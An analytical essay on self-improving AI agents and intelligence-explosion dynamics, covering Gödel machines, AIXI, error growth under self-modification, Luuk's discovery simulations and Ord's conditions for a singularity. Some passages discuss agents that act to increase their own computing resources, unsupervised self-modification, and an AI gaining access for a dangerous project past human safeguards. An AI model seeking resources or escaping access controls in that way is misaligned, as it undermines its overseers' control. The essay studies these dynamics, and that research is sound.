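Even with unlimited computation, a Gödel machine can only make changes that it can prove from its axioms to be improvements. The Löbian obstacle may rule out some rewrites because it prevents a consistent reasoner from proving that its own kind of reasoning is always trustworthy. Proofs of improvement are far out of reach for present AI systems in any case. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement "impractical" and replaces it with experiments. Its coding agents modify their own code, and the system tests the results and keeps an archive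 of agents from which it produces new ones. The agents can't alter the procedure that manages the archive.

A test measures how well the new agent performs now, whereas Schmidhuber's theorem also covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that is meant to close this gap by also taking into account how productive an agent's descendants are.

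### A Gödel machine that starts at the optimum

Suppose a Gödel machine's first program is optimal and earns 10. No rewrite can then be worth more than 10. The target theorem requires a rewrite to be worth more than that, so it is false for every rewrite at every time. If the axioms are true, the machine can't prove it, so it never sets the switchbit. It could search for proofs for ever without changing its code. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his theorem.

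The whole program has to be optimal, including the time it spends on the search. If the part that deals with the world is perfect but the search slows it down, deleting the searcher would be an improvement, and the machine may be able to prove this. It would then rewrite itself once and stop. The perfectly informed optimiser lacks even this reason to rewrite itself, because its computation is unlimited.

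Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change would do no harm. This version could rewrite itself even at the optimum, but it would only be exchanging one optimal program for another, as any optimiser can when several programs tie for the highest score.

### An agent that learns what computing power is worth

An agent with limited computation often can't prove anything about its options and has to act on estimates. More computing power would make those estimates more accurate, so the agent would usually earn more utility. Hibbard concludes in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) that such an agent will choose actions that increase its computing resources.

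An agent with limited computation has trouble working out how much a faster computer is worth. The obvious method is to calculate what it would do with the faster computer, but it would need that computer to do the calculation quickly. It could simulate the upgrade slowly on its current computer, but the world would keep changing in the meantime.

Hibbard's solution is to let the agent learn from its own record. It looks back at each past action $i$ and scores what has happened since:

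$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u_j}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $u_j$ is the utility the agent received at step $j$, and $\gamma$ is its discount factor. The denominator corrects for the shorter record of recent actions. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent has received half a unit at each of three steps, the sum is 1.355 and the denominator is 0.271, so the score is 5, which is the discounted total of half a unit per step for ever.

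The agent treats these scores as extra observations and builds a model that predicts them along with everything else. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score. If past increases in memory or speed led to higher scores, the model can learn the connection and predict the value of the next increase. The agent never has to simulate its improved self or assume anything about its form.

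Hibbard compares this to a result about chess programs. Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, so you can estimate how strong a deeper-searching program will be before anyone builds it.

This method will work in many situations where a Gödel machine would find no proof, but it offers weaker guarantees. The model extrapolates from past upgrades, so it may be badly wrong about a kind of upgrade the agent has never tried. The model also learns the value of computing power from experience, whereas the Go program could improve by reasoning from the rules alone.

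### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless to a perfect optimiser that correctly predicts its effects. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove that self-modification can be disastrous for an optimiser that is only nearly perfect.

They use Everitt and colleagues' model, in which an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma$ can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their agent chooses almost perfectly. Its first choice, including the successor it installs, gives up at most $\varepsilon$ of the discounted utility it could have had. By step $t$, after a series of self-modifications, the expected loss from that point on, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as

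$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

This happens because discounting makes a loss far in the future small at step 1. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent may overlook a discounted loss of up to $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, which grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

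If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent can earn a discounted total of at most 10, and its permitted error is a thousandth of that. If it installs a chain of successors that earn 1 unit per step for 66 steps and nothing afterwards, the loss measured from the start is less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. But from step 67 onwards, the current version earns nothing when it could have earned 10. An agent that can't modify itself would apply the same standard again at every step, so it would never be more than 0.01 below the best it could still do.

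Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. The table gives the largest possible loss from each step onward for $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.01. The error is measured in lost value for imperfect choices, in utility per step for a wrong utility function, and in probability for wrong beliefs.

| What is slightly wrong | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
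|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Its utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Its beliefs about the world | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The general bounds for the last two rows are

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Neither depends on $t$. An agent that maximises perfectly according to slightly wrong beliefs will install successors that do the same, so its mistakes don't get worse. The same is true if it discounts the future too steeply. In this example, small errors in knowledge do more harm at first, but only errors in choosing can grow through self-modification.

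A higher discount factor slows the growth. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error that is again a thousandth of the maximum, losing everything would take nearly 700 steps. If the designers care about the future only as much as the discount factor implies, there is little to worry about, because by that measure the loss is always worth less than $\varepsilon$. The danger arises when they use discounting to make the calculations manageable but care about the long run.

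These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent would do this badly. Their agent can make any change to itself at any time, and nobody corrects it. Someone who kept a copy of the original program could in principle compare each new version with it and restore the original if necessary. The perfectly informed optimiser doesn't need such a safeguard, because its $\varepsilon$ is zero, which makes the bound zero at every step.

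## What does ignorance of the world add, and what does it slow down?

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, has the opposite problem from the Go program. It has unlimited computation but has to find out which world it is in, so its uncertainty is empirical. Like the agent that studied the two doors, it can gain from learning about the world, which the perfectly informed optimiser cannot. More thinking won't help AIXI, because it has already drawn every conclusion that its observations allow, so it has to wait for new observations.

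### How AIXI learns

As mentioned earlier, AIXI weighs every program that fits its observations, and shorter programs count for more. In Hutter's formula, a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The probability of a string of observations $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, \text{output of } q \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

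Suppose only three programs fit all the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. If the shortest program predicts that the next symbol is a 1 and the other two predict a 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/11, or 73 per cent. If the next symbol is a 0, the shortest program no longer fits, and the other two remain with weights in the ratio 2 to 1.

### At most a thousand wrong guesses

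Ray Solomonoff invented this method of prediction in 1964. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, he published a first estimate of its errors 14 years later. He proved that the total error is finite in any computable world.

In the simplest case, the world produces a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s that some program of $K$ bits can print. The predictor always guesses the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability. Whenever it is wrong, it had given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the programs now ruled out held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, because the true program is never ruled out. The weight can therefore halve at most $K$ times, so the predictor makes at most $K$ wrong guesses. Leike and Hutter give the same limit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

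If a 1,000-bit program can describe the world, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends. Over a million symbols, that is at most one error per thousand guesses on average.

Solomonoff's own bound also covers worlds with real chance. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next symbol at step $t$ is a 0, and $\xi_t$ the predictor's estimate. If the rules of the world have a complexity of $K(\mu)$, then

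$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the world. For 1,000 bits, the first term is about 347. An estimate that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so leaving $c$ aside, the predictor can expect to be that far off for at most about 35,000 steps. (Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a figure twice as large, about 693, because they add up the errors for both symbols.)

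The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A short program can print a trillion 0s and then switch to 1s, and a predictor can't determine from the 0s alone when the switch will happen.

It also applies only to a predictor that weighs the programs exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse slightly inaccurate predictors. They measure the inaccuracy by $\eta$, the average number of extra bits that such a predictor needs to encode its data. Averaged over all worlds, the extra error is at most proportional to $\eta$, but in some worlds of complexity $K$ it can be about $\eta 2^K$. Their proof uses a predictor that starts guessing at random after seeing a particular, very improbable string. If the string has a probability of about one in a million, or $2^{-20}$, the predictor can guess at random for the next 10,485 steps and still need only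 a hundredth of a bit extra on average. In the world where the string does occur, all 10,485 of those predictions are worthless. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks but badly on rare kinds of task.

### Ability can rise without a rewrite

Suppose AIXI sees the 20 random binary digits of a lock's code one at a time, and then has one attempt to open the lock.

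| Digits seen | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 19 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | Certain |

AIXI's program is the same at the end as at the start, even though its chance doubles with every digit and its ability would seem to explode on a graph. The growth stops as soon as there is nothing left to learn. Its speed depends only on how often a digit appears, so the rise takes 20 seconds at one digit per second and 20 years at one per year. Faster thinking makes no difference, because AIXI's thinking already takes no time.

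An agent that learns still follows a single policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of a policy that behaves one way while the history is shorter than 100 steps and another way afterwards. Similarly, when a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, its parameters stay fixed and it adapts through the text in its context, as Li and Teng explain.

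An agent can even learn to plan without changing its program. AIXI learns only its model of the world, and finds its actions by searching through every plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines an alternative called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions from its past ones. At each step it picks the best action, assuming it will then act as predicted. That slightly better action joins the record it uses for its next prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, under a condition that they find plausible but don't prove. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a similar result without that condition.

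AIXI has no reason to replace its program with a better one. The proof that no successor can beat an optimal policy still works if the probabilities are the agent's beliefs instead of the world's own. By its own beliefs AIXI already follows the best policy, which includes any observations it could arrange to make. (This is an inference from AIXI's definition, and it assumes that the world doesn't react to AIXI's program.)

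Learning can still speed up further learning. An agent that learns how to grind lenses can build a telescope, which gives it more to learn from. But the time it takes to build the telescope and wait for a clear night limits the pace of that loop.

### Acting is harder than predicting

The lock was easy because AIXI saw the digits. If it can only try codes one at a time, it may fail 1,048,575 times before it finds the right one. Hutter uses a similar example to show that agents that act have no guarantee like Solomonoff's. When only one action is right and nothing hints at which, any agent may make about $2^K$ mistakes in a world of complexity $K$. If $K$ is 1,000 bits, a predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, but an agent looking for the right action could make about $10^{301}$.

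A single mistake can also permanently reduce an agent's reward. Hutter imagines two worlds in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every step gives a reward of 1, or to hell, where every step gives 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so no agent does well in both worlds.

An agent that expects such traps may never learn that they aren't there, because AIXI learns only what follows from the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" set of starting weights that strongly favours a world in which the agent goes to hell if it ever departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the agent follows the routine, that world looks exactly like the others, so the agent never finds evidence against it. If it is 99 per cent sure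 that leaving the routine leads to hell, leaving is worth at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent will stick to any routine that earns more than that.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes how some starting weights can make AIXI perform badly. It may play one slot machine for ever, or keep repeating a loop, because doing so brings some reward. In one prediction task it gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. These weights are contrived, but AIXI's definition allows them, and no amount of computation corrects them.

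More exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were there. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that applies to any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI. If value is measured from 0 to 1, no such agent is guaranteed to eventually stay less than 0.25 below the best possible value in every computable world. Kim and Lee's own agent sometimes acts at random, and they prove that it can eventually get as close to the best value as its designers like, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its future rewards.

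These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so an agent trapped where no action would help still counts as optimal. This weakness is serious because an agent has to keep trying everything to become optimal in every computable world. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, unless its world can offer nearly the maximum reward for ever. They regard the second outcome as a severe loss of ability, since an agent that can act freely in the real world can almost always harm itself.

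An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves its exploring to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, the chance that it hands over control falls to zero, and it does at least as well as the mentor. This is safer than trying everything, but Mentee isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

### Luuk's model of discovery

In November 2026 Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, published *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The paper models how much faster intelligence makes discovery when every idea needs a test. This is the model mentioned earlier, in which some discoveries make others possible.

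The agent can switch each of 100 real hypotheses on or off, and the combination determines a score called fitness. The effect of each switch depends on the positions of two, four or six others, so a change that helps now might have done harm earlier. Most scenarios also include useless hypotheses that never affect fitness, up to nine for every real one. The agent can test a real hypothesis only after confirming the ones it builds on.

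At each step the agent chooses a hypothesis and tests it. If the change raises fitness, the agent keeps it and may gain access to new hypotheses. If not, it has wasted the test. The agent's intelligence, $\beta$, is the probability that it picks the available hypothesis that would raise fitness most. Otherwise it picks one at random. Luuk calls an agent with $\beta = 1$ an oracle, a term that here has nothing to do with the halting problem. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is.

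The formula for the speed-up follows directly. Let $r$ be the share of the available hypotheses that would raise fitness. The agent's chance of choosing one of them is

$$p(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

because it either picks the best one deliberately or finds a good one by luck. It needs $1/p(\beta)$ tests on average to find one, so the more intelligent of two agents is faster by a factor of

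$$M = \frac{p(\beta_{\text{high}})}{p(\beta_{\text{low}})}$$

For an oracle and an agent with $\beta = 0.1$, this is $1/(0.1 + 0.9r)$:

| Share of hypotheses that would help | Oracle's advantage |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 |
| Almost none | Nearly 10 |

As good hypotheses become rarer, luck matters less and the advantage approaches its upper limit of $\beta_{\text{high}}/\beta_{\text{low}}$, which is 10 here.

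The ceiling depends on what the model assumes about the weaker agent. An agent with $\beta = 0.1$ spots the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether there are ten others or a billion. If $\beta_{\text{low}}$ is 0, the oracle's advantage is $1/r$, which grows without limit as $r$ approaches 0. Real researchers probably find it harder to spot a good idea as the number of bad ones grows. If so, their $\beta$ would fall as the problem got harder, and the advantage of a much more intelligent agent could keep growing.

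### What the simulations found

Luuk ran each of five levels of intelligence 100 times in six scenarios and recorded how long the agents took to make every improvement they could find. The agents start with 70 per cent of the real hypotheses confirmed in the first two scenarios and 10 per cent in the other four. The "gates" in the table are ten hypotheses that many others depend on and that need slow authorisation. Testing one takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

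| Scenario | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Oracle's time | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Much known, three useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

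Every result in the last column is below the ceiling of 9. The agent with $\beta = 0.9$ was up to 82 times faster than an agent that chose almost entirely at random, although the formula's ceiling is 1,000. The random agent does better than the formula suggests because it never repeats a test, so it gradually eliminates the useless hypotheses.

The oracle needs 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, which is about nine tests in both cases. If a test takes a month, the oracle needs nine months and the agent with $\beta = 0.1$ needs more than seven years. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1 makes the agent at most 12 per cent faster, so further intelligence beyond 0.9 saves very little time.

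The oracle in this model always knows which hypothesis is best, but it still has to test it. The perfectly informed optimiser would skip the test and use the discovery, because it already knows the result. Luuk acknowledges that the oracle is an unrealistically generous limit, because an agent with that much foresight would not have the incomplete knowledge that the model is about.

Luuk also concludes that gates slow intelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, gates make the agent with $\beta = 0.9$ take about five times as long, and the agent with $\beta = 0.1$ only 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms, they add 41 units of time for the more intelligent agent and 56 for the less intelligent one.

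The paper recommends restricting what AI systems can do and know instead of how intelligent they are. The model's figures alone don't support that choice, because in the physical scenario, lowering $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.1 causes a delay about nine times as long as adding gates does. Luuk argues against limiting intelligence for other reasons, including that a less intelligent system would be less useful and that someone else could build a more intelligent one.

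### The dilemma for a fast takeoff

The first two scenarios differ only in the useless hypotheses. Without them, even a poor chooser soon finds what works, taking 22 units of time, and the more intelligent agent is only 1.8 times faster, at 12.2 units. Adding them slows both agents, to 98 and 13.1 units. The more intelligent agent is then 7.5 times faster, because the poor chooser has slowed down much more.

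Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when people are very unsure which ideas will work. But in the physical world, they settle that uncertainty with experiments, which take time. A large advantage over human researchers is therefore compatible with slow progress.

This is a good reason not to infer a short timescale from a large advantage. But the dilemma doesn't rule out a short timescale, which depends on how many tests have to follow one another and how long each takes. Nine one-day tests in a row would take nine days, which would be a fast takeoff. The model's landscape is artificial, so it doesn't show how many tests a real technology would need.

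The model also limits the effect of intelligence to the speed of discovery. The agents all end up with about the same fitness, whatever their $\beta$. The model can't represent an intelligent agent that thinks of something nobody else would ever have considered.

$\beta$ also stays fixed during a run, so the agent never becomes better at choosing. It improves itself only in the way already mentioned, through discoveries that open up others. Letting $\beta$ rise wouldn't change the conclusion much, since no $\beta$ can exceed the oracle's. The conclusion would change if there were a way to make the tests faster or fewer.

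### Can intelligence save time on tests?

Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. A very intelligent agent might invent a quicker method, replace the usual experiment with a less demanding one or test several ideas at once. Luuk replies that a new method must also be tested, and that this takes as long as any other test. But the agent has to test the method only once. If nine discoveries each need a test of 100 units of time, and the agent first spends 100 units testing a method that cuts later tests to 10, it finishes in 190 units instead of 900. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

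The model also allows only one test at a time. If the nine discoveries came in three groups of three, each group building on the one before, an oracle with three laboratories could finish in 300 units. An agent with no intelligence could do the same with about 1,000 laboratories by testing every available hypothesis at once. Luuk answers that running experiments in parallel gets more of them done but doesn't shorten a long one, and that later experiments often depend on earlier results. This is right, but it means the minimum time depends on the longest chain of dependent tests, which may take much less time than running every test in sequence.

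Each test in the model gives a yes or no answer about one hypothesis. Real experiments can provide evidence about many at once, as when learning one digit of the lock's code rules out half of the remaining codes. Luuk argues that richer results would save little, because the oracle already wastes almost no tests. But the oracle still needs a separate test for every discovery, while one well-designed experiment might confirm several.

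Reasoning could make some tests unnecessary. Luuk quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence, but replies that such conclusions become knowledge only when someone confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception and admits that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

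This omission matters especially for an agent with unlimited computation. Luuk asks why Archimedes, despite his brilliance, didn't discover relativity, and lists things he lacked, including algebraic notation, calculus, the planetary observations of Brahe and Kepler, and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. With unlimited computation, Archimedes could have worked out the mathematics himself, but he would still have needed the observations.

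Modern laboratories also do both kinds of work. Luuk cites an estimate of $10^{33}$ possible drug-like molecules, each of which takes days or weeks to make and years to test in patients. Known physical laws largely determine how a molecule behaves in a test tube, so an agent with unlimited computation could calculate it. Its effect in a particular patient also depends on facts about that patient, which someone has to measure. Such an agent would need far fewer experiments than a drug company, but nobody has estimated how many fewer.

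### Where tests are quick

Luuk accepts that the argument is much weaker in purely digital domains, where agents can run tests quickly and in parallel. Genewein and colleagues give an example in which AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, confirmed that they were real and drafted repairs, all without human help. Intelligence gives a large advantage on this kind of problem because the number of possible flaws is enormous and most guesses about where they are will be wrong, but checking each guess requires only a computer.

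An agent with unlimited computation could run many digital tests instantly. Running a program whose code the agent has is a calculation, so it resolves logical rather than empirical uncertainty. The agent would still have to wait for answers from people and from computers it couldn't inspect.

Designing better AI is largely a digital activity, so Luuk's argument applies less to how fast AI software could improve than to how fast AI could develop new materials or medicines. But real developers have limited computation and often have to train a new model to find out how good it is, so their tests can be slow even though they are digital.

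Experiments may also be unnecessary if people already know enough. Luuk concedes that if existing knowledge is sufficient for some dangerous project, an AI system would only have to combine that knowledge and get the access it needed to act. The time needed for discovery would then no longer protect anyone, and the delay would come from the people and safeguards that control access.

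## When does improvement become explosive?

An agent that lacks knowledge or computation can improve itself, but the improvements may taper off, continue at a steady pace or come faster and faster. Which happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and on how long each one takes.

### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion start from a single equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes as

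$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

Here $A$ is a measure of ability, and the left side is how fast it rises. The constant $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ determines how strongly greater ability speeds up progress. The table shows what happens if $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 1.

| $r$ | Kind of growth | Ability at time 0.5 | At time 0.9 | At time 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
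| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 |

If $r$ is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. If $r$ is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the last row, ability passes every finite level before time 1.

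Ord calls this a singularity, meaning only that the curve rises towards a vertical line at some date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The equation may describe much of the rise well but fail as the system nears some limit.

The value of $r$ depends on two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones separated in a 1995 model of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

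$L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ is positive, because new ideas get harder to find. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the labour. $L$ is then proportional to $A$, and the equation becomes the first one with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth is faster than exponential if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

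In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask how many times output doubles when research input doubles once. In Jones's equation this number is $\lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 exactly when $r$ is. For AI software they cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think software improvements alone have about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress if regulation and other human obstacles don't intervene.

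Even if $r$ is above 1, progress may be slow for a long time. For example, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give a ratio of 1.2 and an $r$ of 1.1, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about seven and a half years, compared with ten at a steady pace. The difference grows with more doublings. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. That is about 43 doublings, which would take about 14 years instead of 43. If the first doubling took a week, they would take about 14 weeks.

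### Progress comes in steps

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain feeds back immediately. Ord points out that in real feedback loops, each cycle takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

Steps in AI development take much longer. According to Davidson and colleagues, training a new leading model takes about three months. Improvements in chip technology take many months to have their full effect, because factories must adopt them and then produce enough new chips. Building a new factory takes years.

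Suppose that each round adds the square of the current ability, which corresponds to $r = 2$. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If a round takes one unit of time, ability is only 2 at time 1, whereas under the continuous equation it becomes infinite at that time. Growth keeps accelerating in later rounds, but ability is never infinite, because only finitely many rounds come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

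A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of round $n$, and $\Delta A_n$ the ability that the round adds. Ord's theorem states that ability has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

If the durations of the rounds have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, however large the gains are. If the gains have a finite sum, ability stays below some limit even after infinitely many rounds, however short the rounds are. If the durations have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds take place in a finite time and carry ability past every level.

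### Two machines

Two imaginary machines both start with an ability of 1. The first becomes ten times as able every month. The second gains only one point per round of improvement, but its first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

| Months since the start | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.998 | 10 | 11 |
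| 2 | 100 | Infinite |

The second machine meets both conditions because its generation times add up to two months and its gains of one point per generation add up to an infinite total. The first machine has enormous gains but does not meet the time condition, so it has no singularity.

Ord gives a more extreme pair of loops. In the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of time, and each multiplies the current ability $A$ by $2^{A}$. Starting from 1, ability is a 620-digit number after four rounds. This loop has no singularity, because the times add up to infinity. It takes 12,367 rounds to reach time 10 and about 272 million to reach time 20. In the second loop, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ and adds only $1/n$ to ability. The gains shrink, but they add up to infinity, and all the rounds together take about 100.6 units of time, so this loop does have a singularity.

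Yudkowsky's early argument about computers that keep doubling in speed also meets both conditions, since its doubling times add up to four years. Ord traces a model of this kind to Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each time. Generation $n$ only has to be $n^2$ times as fast as the first, though $n$ times as fast is not enough.

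Physical machines can't satisfy the condition forever. The second machine's thousandth round would have to last about $10^{-301}$ months. If no round can take less than an hour, the machine reaches that limit after ten rounds and then grows linearly, gaining one point an hour. After four months it has about 1,470 points, while the first machine has 10,000.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short. An agent may take seconds to rewrite the software tools around it, but he expects this loop to run out of improvements if the model inside the agent stays the same. By contrast, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

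### Faster than exponential without a singularity

An intelligence explosion is possible without a singularity, because improvement can accelerate and raise ability far above its starting level even if every generation takes the same amount of time.

Suppose ability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in the first year, compared with threefold if growth had stayed at 10 per cent a month. In the second year it rises about 260,000-fold more. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Ord uses the same pattern to warn against treating rising growth rates as the sign of an approaching singularity.

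Shrinking doubling times aren't a sign of one either. In the loop that went from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, each round took one unit of time, but the average time per doubling fell from 1 to 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18. It keeps falling towards zero because each round contains more doublings than the last.

With a continuous equation, growth is faster than exponential without a singularity only in a narrow range of cases. One example is progress proportional to $A \log A$, where $A$ is ability. Progress proportional to any fixed power of $A$ above 1 produces a singularity. When progress comes in steps, gains that rise faster than ability normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

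Ord suggests that a real explosion might have four phases. First, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. Growth then becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the research and shortens the loop. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and could still be extremely fast. Finally, ability levels off near some limit.

The choice of scale can also create a singularity. Ord imagines measuring a system by how long it works on average between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Hutter's alternative scale for chess programs also goes to infinity at perfect play. A perfectly informed optimiser with a well-defined best plan would score infinity on such a scale from the start, without having improved.

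### The four cases

Ord's theorem also applies to the four combinations of knowledge and computation, although he doesn't discuss them. Here, ability means the expected utility that a system's policy can reach, and a round is anything that raises it, including learning. The results are inferences from the theorem and these definitions.

| | Can the gains have an infinite sum? | Can the generation times have a finite sum? |
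|---|---|---|
| Perfectly informed optimiser | No, because every gain is zero | Makes no difference |
| Go program that knows the rules | No, because perfect play is a ceiling | Only if computers could speed up without limit |
| AIXI | Not if utility has an upper limit | Only if useful observations could arrive ever faster |
| People and present AI systems | Unknown | Only if both thinking and testing could speed up without limit |

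The perfectly informed optimiser already follows the best plan, so each round adds nothing. Infinitely many zeros still add up to zero. It therefore fails the second condition even if it can rewrite itself a million times a second. It doesn't have ordinary exponential growth either, because any growth requires at least one gain above zero. (In worlds with no best plan, gains above zero are possible, but they add up to an infinite total only if utility has no upper limit.)

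The Go program can improve quickly without approaching a singularity. Suppose that perfect play scores 1, the program starts at 0, and each round of improvement takes a day and closes half of the remaining gap. After ten days it scores about 0.999. If each round instead took half as long as the last, the program would complete infinitely many rounds in two days. That would satisfy the time condition, but the program's score would only reach 1, the maximum.

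As Hutter noted, even if there is a maximum possible score, a system that starts far below it can still undergo something like an explosion. If the maximum is 1, a program that starts at 0.9 can improve its score by only a ninth, while one that starts at a millionth can improve a millionfold. For most of that improvement, its growth may fit an accelerating curve better than any other.

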